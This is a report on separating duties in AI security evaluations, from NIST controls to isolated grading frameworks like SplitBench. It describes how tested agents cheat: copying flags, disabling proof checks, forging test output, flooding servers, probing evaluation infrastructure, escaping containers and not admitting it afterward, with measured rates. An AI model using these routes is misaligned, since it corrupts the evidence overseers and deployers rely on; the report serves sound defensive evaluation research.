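# Separating evaluators, fixtures and merge authority from the system under test in AI security evaluation

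## The roles in an AI security evaluation and the case for keeping them apart

An AI security evaluation tests either how well an AI system resists attack and stays within its limits, or how capable it is of carrying out attacks. Developers consult the results before they release a model, and other companies consult them before they deploy one. A result is evidence only if neither the tested system nor the company that built it could have produced it except through the system's actual performance on the test. The test also has to be safe. It may direct an AI agent (a language model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps) to break into systems, so no person or machine involved should have more power over live systems than the job requires. The usual answer to both problems is separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can both carry it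 out and approve it.

Research on resistance centres on indirect prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions contained in text it reads while working. *Ajar* (2026), a paper on defences for agents, describes two usual measures: attack success, the share of attacks that work, and benign utility, how much of its legitimate work the agent still gets done. The second is needed because an agent that refused every request would look perfectly secure on the first. *Ajar* adds a third measure, the privilege that a defence leaves open. Capability tests instead give the agent a target to attack. ExploitGym supplies an input that triggers a software flaw and asks the agent to turn it into a working exploit, in 898 cases. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of this literature, lists the best result as of July 2026 as 157 cases solved, by Claude Mythos Preview. The same review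 reports that injected instructions compromised an agent built on the much older GPT-4 in roughly 24% of 1,054 cases. Resistance and capability scores measure different things, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

A good result is less obvious in a test of capability than in a test of resistance. A company selling a security tool wants a high attacking score, but a company that has promised tighter safeguards above some level of capability may prefer a low one. The worry in that case is that the agent underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Below, a "pass" means whichever result benefits the developer.

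### One run from task to decision

Suppose a company has built an assistant that reads and answers a firm's email, and wants to know whether a hostile message can make it act against the firm's interests. The *system under test* is the assistant, including the model and the tools and software around it. The *developer* is the organisation that builds the assistant and gains from a good result. The *evaluator* is the person, team or organisation that designs and runs the test and reports the result. A department of the developer can be the evaluator. An *outside evaluator* is not part of the developer, and an *embedded evaluator* is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with continuing access.

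The evaluator first sets a task, such as answering a customer's question about a late delivery, and writes down before the run what will count as success and what as a breach. Someone on the evaluator's side then prepares the *fixtures*: the inputs, expected answers, mock services, planted weaknesses, attack cases and starting states. In this example, they are a mailbox of invented messages, a mock mail service that records outgoing mail without sending it, and one message with an instruction planted in it. Some of this material is *hidden data*, which the system under test must not see, including which message contains the planted instruction and what the grader will look for.

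The agent then reads the mailbox, calls its tools and writes a reply, while the evaluator watches and can stop the run. Because the mail service is a mock, the agent needs no *production credential* (a key, token or account that works on live systems).

When the agent has finished, the *grader* turns the evidence into a pass, a fail or a score. In coding tests, according to *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026), that evidence can be files the agent produced, the results of running tests against its code, or effects it caused. For the email assistant, the grader reads the mock service's record and checks whether the customer got a correct answer and whether a confidential file was sent outside the company. Coding tasks are harder because the grader usually has to run what the agent wrote, so the agent can still affect what happens after it has stopped working. Houlamy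 and colleagues built their SplitBench framework to contain this problem.

The evaluator repeats this over many cases and reports the rates, the configuration it tested and any runs it abandoned. The developer then makes the final decisions. Someone with *merge authority*, the right to accept a change into the official version of code, tests or configuration, accepts or rejects the new version, and someone decides whether to release it to customers.

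A capability test follows the same steps, but a deliberately weak program replaces the mailbox, and the hidden data includes a known solution. In this test the agent's assigned job is to attack, so a leak in the test environment endangers other people. This happened in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The agent and its test, the developer and its evaluator

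People use "independent evaluation" for two largely unrelated arrangements, a technical one that separates the AI system from the machinery that tests it and an organisational one that stops the developer from influencing the evaluator's judgement.

The technical arrangement guards against *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Houlamy and colleagues give an example from a coding benchmark in which the agent has to extend a scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" returns "ace". An agent that can read the expected value "ace" in the tests can write a program that returns those three letters without building the feature. This can happen without any person intending it, so a more honest evaluator would not prevent it. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which grew out of a workshop on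 autonomous agents in computer security, asks researchers to distrust agent benchmarks as they would any other system that makes security claims.

The organisational arrangement guards against a developer that picks easy cases, reruns the test until it gets a result it likes, or omits bad results. Even a perfectly isolated grader can't prevent these. Houlamy and colleagues explicitly treat the benchmark's authors, the isolation mechanism and the framework's own components as trusted. That assumption is sensible when the adversary is the agent, but unfounded if the benchmark's authors work for the company whose product is being tested.

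Involving an outside party does not guarantee technical separation either. Siddik recounts a case, based on Anthropic's own preliminary account, in which a third party supplied the environment for a hacking exercise. The prompt described an offline simulation, but the environment had live Internet access, and Anthropic's models reached real organisations' systems.

### Where the idea comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which underlie most of what follows. The first, separation of privilege, holds that a lock needing two keys, like that of a bank safe-deposit box, is more robust than a lock needing one. The paper credits this observation to Roger Needham in 1973. Once the lock is shut, the keys can be kept in different places and entrusted to different programs, organisations or individuals,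 after which "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what is inside. This covers both arrangements above, since an agent and a grader are distinct programs, and a developer and an outside evaluator are distinct organisations. The second principle, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with the fewest powers needed to complete the job. This limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of programs and users to investigate when something goes wrong. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), a lecture for a university course in computer security, still reproduces the paper's original page.

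David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney made the commercial case for separating roles in 1987. Military policy concentrated on who could read a secret, but businesses worry at least as much about fraud and error in their records. Bookkeepers had long known not to let the clerk who orders the goods also approve the payment. Clark and Wilson's most basic separation-of-duty rule for computers is that whoever creates or certifies a procedure for changing the records may not run it on live data. Their paper prompted a three-day workshop that October. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then called the National Bureau of Standards, is listed among the sponsors in its *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

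The rule was too rigid for some real offices. Nash and Poland examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and found that it enforced a sensible separation of duty while failing Clark and Wilson's rules. They also described a dynamic form of separation, in which what a person may do depends on what they have already done. Small evaluation teams need this form because it lets two engineers both write and review fixtures, provided that neither approves their own.

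Most organisations now work from a catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. Three of its entries are relevant here.

AC-5, "Separation of Duties", requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and then to define access permissions that support the separation. The second requirement matters more, because documenting a separation does not enforce it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "principal" as the entity to which a computer grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. If the agent and the grader run under one account, they are one principal to the computer, even if the policy separates them. NIST adds that the people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. In an evaluation, this means that whoever sets the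 agent's permissions should not keep the only log of what the agent did. AC-5 is meant to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", so two parties who agree to cheat can still do so. It also refers to the duties of individuals, a term that hardly fits an agent. AC-6, on least privilege, expressly includes processes acting on behalf of users, so it is a firmer basis for restricting the agent itself.

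CA-2(1) calls for independent assessors, who must have no perceived or actual conflicts of interest over the system's development, operation or management. They may not assess their own work, act as management or employees of the organisation they serve, or become its advocates. An in-house team can qualify. If an organisation is too small to have independent assessors, NIST accepts a careful review of the results by independent experts instead. CA-8(1) applies the same standard of impartiality to penetration testing, which is an authorised attempt to break into a system. All parties agree the rules of engagement before the test starts.

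The wording of all three dates from 2020 and still stands. NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 mainly to deal with software updates and patches, and its list of changes includes none of the three. No official version for AI agents exists yet. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project that had "AI" in its name until October 2026, proposes adaptations for single agents and for groups of agents, but the one draft on its page concerns predictive AI. Applying AC-5 or CA-2(1) to an agent evaluation is therefore an analogy, though a reasonable one.

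### Limits on the evaluator

CA-2(1) restricts the evaluator as well as the developer. An evaluator who finds a weakness, writes the repair and merges it will be assessing their own work at the next test. An evaluator who can block or approve a release has begun to act as management, and will have a decision to defend when the results are questioned. NIST separates these jobs by having the assessor produce a report while, under a different control, CA-6, a senior official authorises the system to operate and accepts the risk.

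An evaluator rarely needs production credentials to run a test on mock services, and if it holds them anyway, an agent that escapes into the evaluator's environment may find them.

An embedded evaluator is harder to fit into this scheme than the others. One enhancement of AC-6 prohibits privileged access by outsiders, but it counts guest researchers and contractors as insiders if the organisation gives them status equivalent to an employee's. Embedded evaluators may need that status to see anything useful, yet CA-2(1) forbids them to act as employees. Broad read-only access would probably satisfy both requirements.

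### How a forged pass weakens the evidence

The case for paying for any of this is a matter of probability. Take a system that is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and a test that sound systems pass 95% of the time and unsound ones 5% of the time. (The figures are invented for the illustration.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system which passes is sound is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.95$$

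Now let an unsound system forge a pass in 30% of the cases that it would otherwise fail. Its pass rate rises from 5% to 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 33.5%, and the same calculation gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.335} \approx 0.74$$

The share of passing systems that are unsound has risen from roughly one in twenty to one in four. A forgery rate of 1% would leave confidence that a passing system is sound at about 94%, and a rate of 10% would leave it at about 87%. If every unsound system could forge a pass every time, a pass would slightly lower confidence, to 49%, because only sound systems would ever fail.

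A better test would not fix this. Even if sound systems always passed and unsound ones never passed honestly, with forgery still at 30%, confidence that a system that passed is sound would reach only 77%.

More testing may not help either. Without forgery, two passes in a row would raise confidence that the system is sound to 99.7%. But forgery probably relies on a specific vulnerability, and a system that has found it can exploit it every time. If 30% of unsound systems always forge and the rest never do, a second pass raises confidence only from 74% to 75%. Forgery barely weakens the evidence from a fail, which in the original example still implies a 93% chance that the system is unsound, down from 95%.

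The arithmetic is the same whoever forges the result. If the developer runs the honest test eight times, independently, and reports only the best result, an unsound system gets at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Confidence that the system is sound after the reported pass is then about 75%. The damage is almost the same as from an agent that rewrites its own grades, even though nobody has touched a test file. The two arrangements therefore belong in one discussion, although they need different remedies.

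Forgery matters even when a system comes from a reputable developer and is probably sound. Starting from 90% confidence rather than even odds, a pass with forgery still leaves 96% confidence. But forgery raises the share of unsound systems among those that pass from about 0.6% to 3.8%, and the test is meant to catch those systems. The case for separation is weaker where forgery is rare, because separation takes money and time and would then add little. How often agents and developers forge results is an empirical question.

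### Who should hold which power

Most of the assignments below follow from least privilege and from the ban on assessing one's own work. The power to stop a run is an exception. When a capability test goes wrong, stopping it quickly matters more than who has the authority to stop it, so several parties, including the developer, should be able to do so. Siddik wants the test protocol to state who is responsible for pauses, escalation and notification. The evaluator should report every stop, because a developer that could quietly stop failing runs would have another form of the eight-tries trick.

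The table is a summary written for this report and does not reproduce a published standard. It covers the evaluation whose result the developer will cite. The developer can write any other tests for its own use. The "merge" column refers to the system's own code. Changes to the fixtures and the grader also need a second person on the evaluator's side.

| Role | Read hidden data | Write fixtures | Change the grader | Merge | Hold production credentials | Stop a run | Publish |
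|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Grader (the component) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Evaluator, in-house, outside or embedded | Yes | Yes, with a second reviewer | Yes, with a second reviewer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's engineers | No | No | No | Propose only | No | Yes, on the record | Own account only |
| Developer's holder of merge authority | No | No | No | Yes, except own changes | No | Yes, on the record | Own account only |
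| Developer's operations staff | No | No | No | No | Yes, outside the test | Yes, on the record | No |

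## How a tested agent can change its own result, and how often it does

The forgery rates in the calculation above are illustrations. To find real rates, researchers have studied both what an agent could do to its own score and what agents actually do, and the findings differ greatly. Most of the evidence comes from coding tests, but two government institutes have also searched the records of their hacking tests.

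### Six routes to an unearned score

The simplest way for an agent to change its own result is to look up the answers. In Cybench, an agent solves puzzles from past hacking competitions by finding a secret string called a flag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that GPT-5 had searched the web for published walkthroughs of the puzzles and copied flags from them.

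An agent can also alter the checks. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required a proof in Lean, a language whose software verifies proofs mechanically. The agent submitted an invalid proof with a setting that turned off part of the verification. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch in a separate environment, as designed, but still gave the submission full marks.

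An agent forges the report when it leaves the checks alone but changes the results they appear to give. SWE-bench asks agents to repair real bugs in open-source software, then runs the project's tests in a container that also holds the agent's changes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that one nine-line file among those changes could turn every reported result into a pass.

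*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found models writing programs that kept state from one test to the next. The programs counted how many times they had run and changed their answers accordingly, so one program could pass two contradictory tests. This breaks graders' usual assumption that a program handles each test independently.

An agent can mislead the grader by exploiting the gap between what the evaluator wants to know and what the grader checks. On CVE-Bench, the agent is supposed to exploit a known vulnerability in a server, and in some tasks the grader checks only whether the server has stopped responding. CAISI found GPT-4o flooding the server with random data until it went down. If the grader is a language model, the agent can also write text meant to sway it.

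The last route is to use access that the task does not need. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside Internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure setup.

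An agent can combine several of these methods in a single run. Zheng and colleagues traced 419 episodes of reward hacking step by step. In 106 of them, the agent got in through one kind of weakness and changed the score through another. Most often, it first gained control of something the grader trusted, then used that to supply its own reward. The median first attempt at cheating came 60% of the way through the run, after a stretch of legitimate work.

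### What BenchJack could do to ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes:

- The agent and the grader share an environment, or even a process.
- The expected answers ship with the test, somewhere the agent can reach.
- The grader runs or parses material that the agent controls.
- An AI grader reads the agent's output with no protection against instructions planted in it.
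- Loose text matching gives credit for likely keywords.
- The scoring logic rewards something easier than the task.
- The grader trusts output, such as a test log, that the agent could have influenced.
- The agent has permissions it doesn't need, such as administrator rights or open Internet access.

BenchJack is an automated auditor that runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It first reads a benchmark's code and maps every point where the grader handles something the agent controls. It then checks that map against the eight classes of flaw and lists the flaws it finds. Finally, it writes an exploit and keeps revising it to raise the score. The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official entry point, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on what a model could see and do in a real run. It must not solve any of the tasks, so every point it scores is unearned.

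Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on all but AgentBench, a mixed collection of tasks where the exploit scored below 90%. BenchJack listed 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task did nearly all the damage. The most common causes of a near-perfect score were a shared environment and trust in output that the agent could influence.

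The researchers asked a second coding agent to patch the flaws. One round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified (a vetted subset of SWE-bench) and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. In both, the grader shared an environment with the agent, a design flaw that no small patch could fix. On four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and to zero on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena and the desktop benchmark OSWorld.

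Zero here means BenchJack could find nothing more. Zheng and colleagues gave it tasks from Terminal-Bench 3 that agents were known to have exploited, and it recovered the complete chain of weaknesses in only 23% of cases. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they were promoting a rival tool and ran BenchJack with its exploit-writing stage switched off, but a clean result from a single auditor is still weak evidence that a test is secure.

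### How often agents do it

Published cheating rates for real agents range from 0.1% to 78%, largely because researchers have counted different things. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, CAISI) searched logs that CAISI had collected for other purposes. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) and *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) audited runs from their own tests of long engineering tasks. ImpossibleBench and *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) use tests designed to tempt agents to cheat.

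| Test | Temptation | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Accidental | Successes due to cheating, as a share of logs | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Accidental | Successes due to cheating, as a share of logs | At least 0.1% by looking up the fix and 0.2% by gaming the tests |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Accidental | Successes due to cheating, as a share of logs | At least 4.8% |
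| OWE-Bench | Accidental | Attempts, as a share of runs | 1.3% |
| SWE-Marathon | Accidental | Attempts, as a share of runs | At least 13.8% |
| ImpossibleBench (GPT-5, strict prompt) | Built in | Successes, as a share of tasks | 1% to 76%, depending on the task set |
| CheatBench (nine agents) | Built in | Attempts, averaged over ten categories | 11% to 78%, depending on the agent |

CAISI's figures give cheating as a share of all logs, but a reader of a score needs to know what share of the successes came from cheating. If agents had passed in 20% of the CVE-Bench logs (an invented figure), then cheating in 4.8% of the logs would account for 24% of the passes. Pooling also hides differences between models. Five models each tried 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, and o4-mini was the only one that gamed the tests. Its five cases were 0.2% of all the logs but 1% of its own. The models are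 also old by now, the newest being GPT-5, from August 2025.

Attempts were far more common than successes. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench logs tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the puzzle, some of them in most of their runs, and no guess ever worked. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. In 132 of the 1,300 runs by Desai and colleagues, the agent submitted work containing a deliberate bypass of the grader, and none of the 132 earned any reward. The rate ranged from 26% of runs for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. On OWE-Bench, tampering with the grader never raised a score, although eight attempts of other kinds did before Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero. The Desai and Cole teams had designed their graders to withstand such attempts, so their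 results show what agents try but can't be read as success rates for ordinary benchmarks.

AISI's post matters most for security evaluation because it covers hacking tests. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat, by searching for solutions online, attacking systems that were not the target, or probing the evaluation software for the answer. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to the behaviour, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them.

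ImpossibleBench tests how agents behave when cheating is the only way to pass. Zhong and colleagues took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by altering an expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to touch the tests. A correct program therefore fails, so any pass is a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of the bug-repair tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other, but only 2.9% of short programming problems with a wrong value.

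These rates depend heavily on the prompt's wording. On short problems with contradictory tests, a strict prompt that told GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests cut its cheating from 92% to 1%. On the bug repairs, a strict prompt lowered the rate only to 54%, from 66% with a loose one, though letting the model hand the task back to a human cut it to 9%. Phan and colleagues object that an obviously contradictory test can look like a broken assignment, and that some agents repair it and openly say so. That probably explains part of the 76%, but it can't explain programs that secretly count their own calls.

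In CheatBench, Phan and colleagues give agents tasks that look achievable and plant leads, such as a log that names a colleague's file. Opening the file counts as cheating, whether or not it improves the agent's score. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next step. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate and Grok 4.7 the highest, but an agent's rate in one kind of work poorly predicts its rate in another. GPT-6 Astra, for example, cheated in every run of the tedious calculation tasks and in none of the software tasks. Phan and colleagues warn that a low cheating rate shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they planted.

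It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Phan and colleagues also found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks. AISI saw no clear trend and suspects that the details of a model's training matter more than its capability. If AISI is right, an evaluator cannot infer a new model's cheating rate from its predecessor's.

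### How a test can be wide open and seldom exploited

BenchJack's near-perfect scores and CAISI's fractions of a percent overlap on one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and both can be true of it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, separate three events that people tend to run together: the test exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the resulting score misleads. In terms of probability,

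$$P(\text{forged pass}) = P(\text{open}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{open}) \times P(\text{credited} \mid \text{used})$$

BenchJack looks for an open route, always takes it, and revises its exploit until the grader gives credit. The second and third factors, taking the route and getting credit for it, are therefore close to 1 by construction, and the score measures the first, whether a route is open. In ordinary runs the second factor can be small, because an agent may not notice the route or may simply solve the task. Zheng and colleagues describe a task on matching customer records in which agents could download the hidden answers. One agent did so, another did the work honestly, and both got the same reward. The third factor can also be small, as it was for the edited tests on SWE-bench Verified.

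Missed cases do not explain the gap. Zhong and colleagues tested AI monitors on transcripts known to contain cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on short problems but only 42–65% on the bug repairs. If CAISI's reviewer caught only 42% of cheats, the true rate would be about 0.7% instead of 0.3%, still far below 100%.

Some studies report much higher rates because they count differently. Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking in 69% of 456 runs, but they had selected those runs from more than 31,000 and included some in which researchers had prompted the agent to cheat. Shao and colleagues put the share at 67% on a set of science problems. Their definition is broad enough to include an agent that got full marks on a sorting task by submitting a published design, with no sign of having searched for one itself. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites a benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen, built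 to study evaluator manipulation, in which agents manipulated the evaluator in roughly half of the episodes.

When judging the score of a particular run, the observed frequency is a better guide than the worst case, because a way to change the result doesn't affect the score if the agent never used it. The worst case should count for more when designing a test, because an opening that agents rarely use now will still be there if they start using it more. The frequency varies with the prompt, the task and the model, as GPT-5's drop from 92% to 1% shows, and a developer may unintentionally raise it by training its next model to maximise scores on similar tests.

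### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, cheating made a headline capability figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly meaningless. The figure was the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR (2026), the outside evaluator that tried to measure it, detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

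An evaluator has to decide how to count such runs. In an invented example, a model attempts one long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats five times and fails twice. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 30%. Counting them as successes gives 80%, and excluding them gives 60%, based on only five runs. The model is below the 50% line on the first count and above it on the other two.

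METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted cheats as failures, its usual practice. The estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) when METR discarded the cheats, and to more than 270 hours, roughly 24 times the lowest figure, when it counted them as successes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate about level with Claude Opus 4.6's and the highest at nearly seven full-time working weeks.

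Each of the three ways to score a cheating run can distort the result. Counting it as a failure understates the model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the resulting figures robust. It still concluded that the model was below the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The developer may prefer the lowest figure, so an evaluator who reports only that figure should explain why.

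### Whether cheating is a capability

One could object that a model that finds hidden source code in a test environment has shown real skill. That may be the skill a hacking test is meant to measure, since criminals do not keep to the intended path either. A server taken down by flooding is also just as unavailable to its users as one taken down by an exploit. On this view, marking such runs as failures makes a dangerous system look safer than it is.

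Finding a loophole does take skill, as the objection says, but it should not earn a higher score. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI review defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. Intent matters because a score should predict something outside the test. An agent fixing a new bug for an employer has no later version of the software to copy the fix from. An agent that floods a server has not shown that it can exploit a vulnerability, which is what people who consult a CVE-Bench score want to know. Giving credit for loopholes also penalises models that follow the instructions more closely.

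How often a model cheats on a test designed for something else is a poor measure of its hacking skill, because it depends on which weaknesses the evaluator happened to leave. The same model would look more skilled in a poorly secured environment than in a well-secured one. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break out of its environment should make that the task, with known barriers and nothing of value behind them.

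Cheats should still be recorded separately. A report can give the honest success rate, the rate including cheats, the number of attempts, and the rules the agent was under. Shao and colleagues propose publishing the difference between the score with the shortcut and the score on the same task without it. Where they could make that comparison, the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. The maximum score on the sorting task was 1.0. In a test of whether a system stays within its limits, an attempt to cheat is a bad result regardless of its effect on the score. For OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues set the eight cheated scores to zero, released the original values with their audit data, and reported that keeping those values would not have changed any model's rank.

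## Grading the work outside the agent's control

Many of the exploits described above succeeded because the grader ran in the environment where the agent had worked, or took its evidence from there. An evaluator can block them by moving the expected answers and the verdict where the agent's code cannot reach them. SplitBench, the framework by Houlamy and colleagues, does this for coding tests.

### Why a stronger sandbox does not protect the score

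A sandbox is a restricted environment, usually a container or a virtual machine, in which an agent can run programs without touching the rest of the computer. It combines an isolation mechanism, which enforces boundaries, with an access policy, which sets what the agent may reach within them. Houlamy and colleagues argue that the known attacks on grading exploit the access policy. In one Terminal-Bench task, for example, the agent can replace the utility that downloads files. After the agent finishes, the test setup calls that utility, which installs a fake test runner that reports success. The agent doesn't need to leave its container, because the benchmark lets it change files there and then runs the tests in the same container.

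A tougher container would not stop the attack, because it would only enforce the same permissions more reliably. Another Terminal-Bench task, polyglot-c-py, has the same problem. The task is to write a program that runs as both Python and C. The tests run it as Python first, then run the compiled C program in the same environment, so the Python code can replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer.

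Zheng and colleagues' tool, BenchShield, traces how an agent's actions can reach its score. Using its seven categories of weakness, they examined which of their 419 recorded exploit episodes each of six common protections would have blocked on its own. A separate environment for the grader would have closed the route in 82–95% of the affected tasks in four categories: the agent sees protected material, changes the grader's files, slips undeclared material into its submission, or supplies its own score. Hardening the sandbox by restricting the agent's low-level system calls and privileges would have closed only 2% of the exposed routes. Blocking outgoing network traffic would have done no better, because almost all the exploits were local.

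These are estimates from past exploits. Nobody reran the agents, which might have found another exploit once the first was blocked. None of the six protections helped when the grader treated a crash as a pass, or when the test accepted work that did not do the task.

A policy works only if the agent cannot break the mechanism that enforces it, so a test of hacking ability needs a strong mechanism as well as a sound policy. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents exploited a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to act outside a container and gain full control of the host machine. SplitBench runs on Docker containers, which share the host's kernel, so Houlamy and colleagues accept that such an exploit would defeat every boundary they configure. An evaluator can reduce that risk by patching the host promptly or by giving each run its own small virtual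 machine.

### Where common frameworks run the code and form the verdict

In any framework that grades code, it matters where the agent's work runs and where the outcome is marked as a pass or a fail. The table follows the comparison by Houlamy and colleagues.

| Framework | Where the agent's code runs during grading | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Usually the sandbox in which the agent worked | Inspect's own process on the host |
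| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container, after the harness applies the agent's patch | The test log from that container |
| METR Task Standard | The agent's container | Scoring code in the same container, under another user account |
| Harbor, shared container | The agent's container | A test script in the same container |
| Harbor, separate verifier | A second container that receives selected files | A test script in the second container |
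| Harbor with Rewardkit Worker | The verifier's container, under an account with few privileges | The task's grader in the same container |
| SplitBench | A fresh environment for each test case | A separate process on the host |

Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, runs its scoring code outside the sandbox, so an agent can't simply edit it. But when a scorer needs to run the agent's program, it typically runs it inside the sandbox, among whatever files, tools and processes the agent left there. The scorer may then be using false measurements even though its own code is unaltered.

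The SWE-bench harness starts from a clean container but loses much of the benefit because it applies the agent's patch before running the tests. Wang and colleagues showed that the patch can alter the test output the harness uses to grade it. According to a note in the harness's code, a patch can print lines that look like passes. The harness catches this only if the test command also exits with an error.

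Harbor, the framework that runs both Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE (a set of long software engineering tasks), leaves more of the choice to the task's author. According to Harbor's documentation, each task supplies a test script that writes the reward to a file inside the environment. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, that environment is the agent's own container. In May, Harbor (2026) introduced an optional second sandbox for verification, which receives only the files the task's author lists. Any program still running stays behind, as does a fake download utility unless the author lists it. DeepSWE uses a separate verifier but applies the agent's whole patch there, including any extra files the patch creates.

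Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zeng and others moved the verifier to a separate container with a clean image and hardened it over several rounds. The strongest attacker that could read the verifier's code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on their Terminal-Bench tasks. This looks much worse than Zheng and colleagues' estimate that 82–95% of old exploits would have stopped working, probably because the attacker in the experiment could study the new arrangement and find other exploits.

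According to Harbor, its ordinary Rewardkit copies a task's tests into the container and checks the agent's workspace there. The Rewardkit Worker, proposed in October 2026 after an audit of Terminal-Bench's verifiers, lets a grader run the submitted code under an account with few privileges, so that the code no longer reports its own result. The expected answers stay in the same container, protected by file permissions. All of a task's test cases also share that container, and each task author has to choose to use the Worker. According to the Worker's design document, a submitted program can still forge its result if the grader relies on its exit code. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt the Worker, which is probably a much smaller change for an existing benchmark than rebuilding its grading around SplitBench.

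### SplitBench on one task

Programming competitions have faced a simpler version of this problem. In a 2021 survey of attacks on their automatic graders, Martin Mareš recommended keeping trusted grading components apart from submissions and connecting the two through a narrow, well-defined interface. A coding agent leaves behind a whole modified environment rather than the single program a contestant submits, so SplitBench first reduces that environment to a limited set of files.

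The DeepSWE string-slicing task from the first section shows the rest. The agent has to modify the interpreter, the program that runs the scripting language, so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns "ace".

1. The agent edits the interpreter in its own environment. It can try out any expressions it likes, but those runs do not count towards the result. When it has finished, SplitBench shuts the environment down.
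2. SplitBench captures the work by comparing the files in the interpreter's repository with the originals and keeping the ones that changed. It leaves out the repository's test files, its stored build results and everything outside the repository, so doctored tests and fake utilities stay behind.
3. It copies the changed files onto a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the modified interpreter there.
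4. For each group of tests, it starts another fresh environment from that build, with no network access, and sends in the inputs only. The interpreter receives `"abcdef"[::2]`, while "ace" stays outside.
5. A small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on each input and returns whatever value comes out. It contains no expected answers and does not check whether the value is right.
6. SplitBench checks that the reply has the agreed format and size.
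7. A separate program on the host, the Oracle, compares the returned values with the expected ones in the hidden data. The agent passes only if every check succeeds in every group of tests.

In the original benchmark, a single test file holds the input, the expected value and the comparison, and runs alongside the agent's code. The conversion splits 12 such tests, with 109 inputs in total, into four groups.

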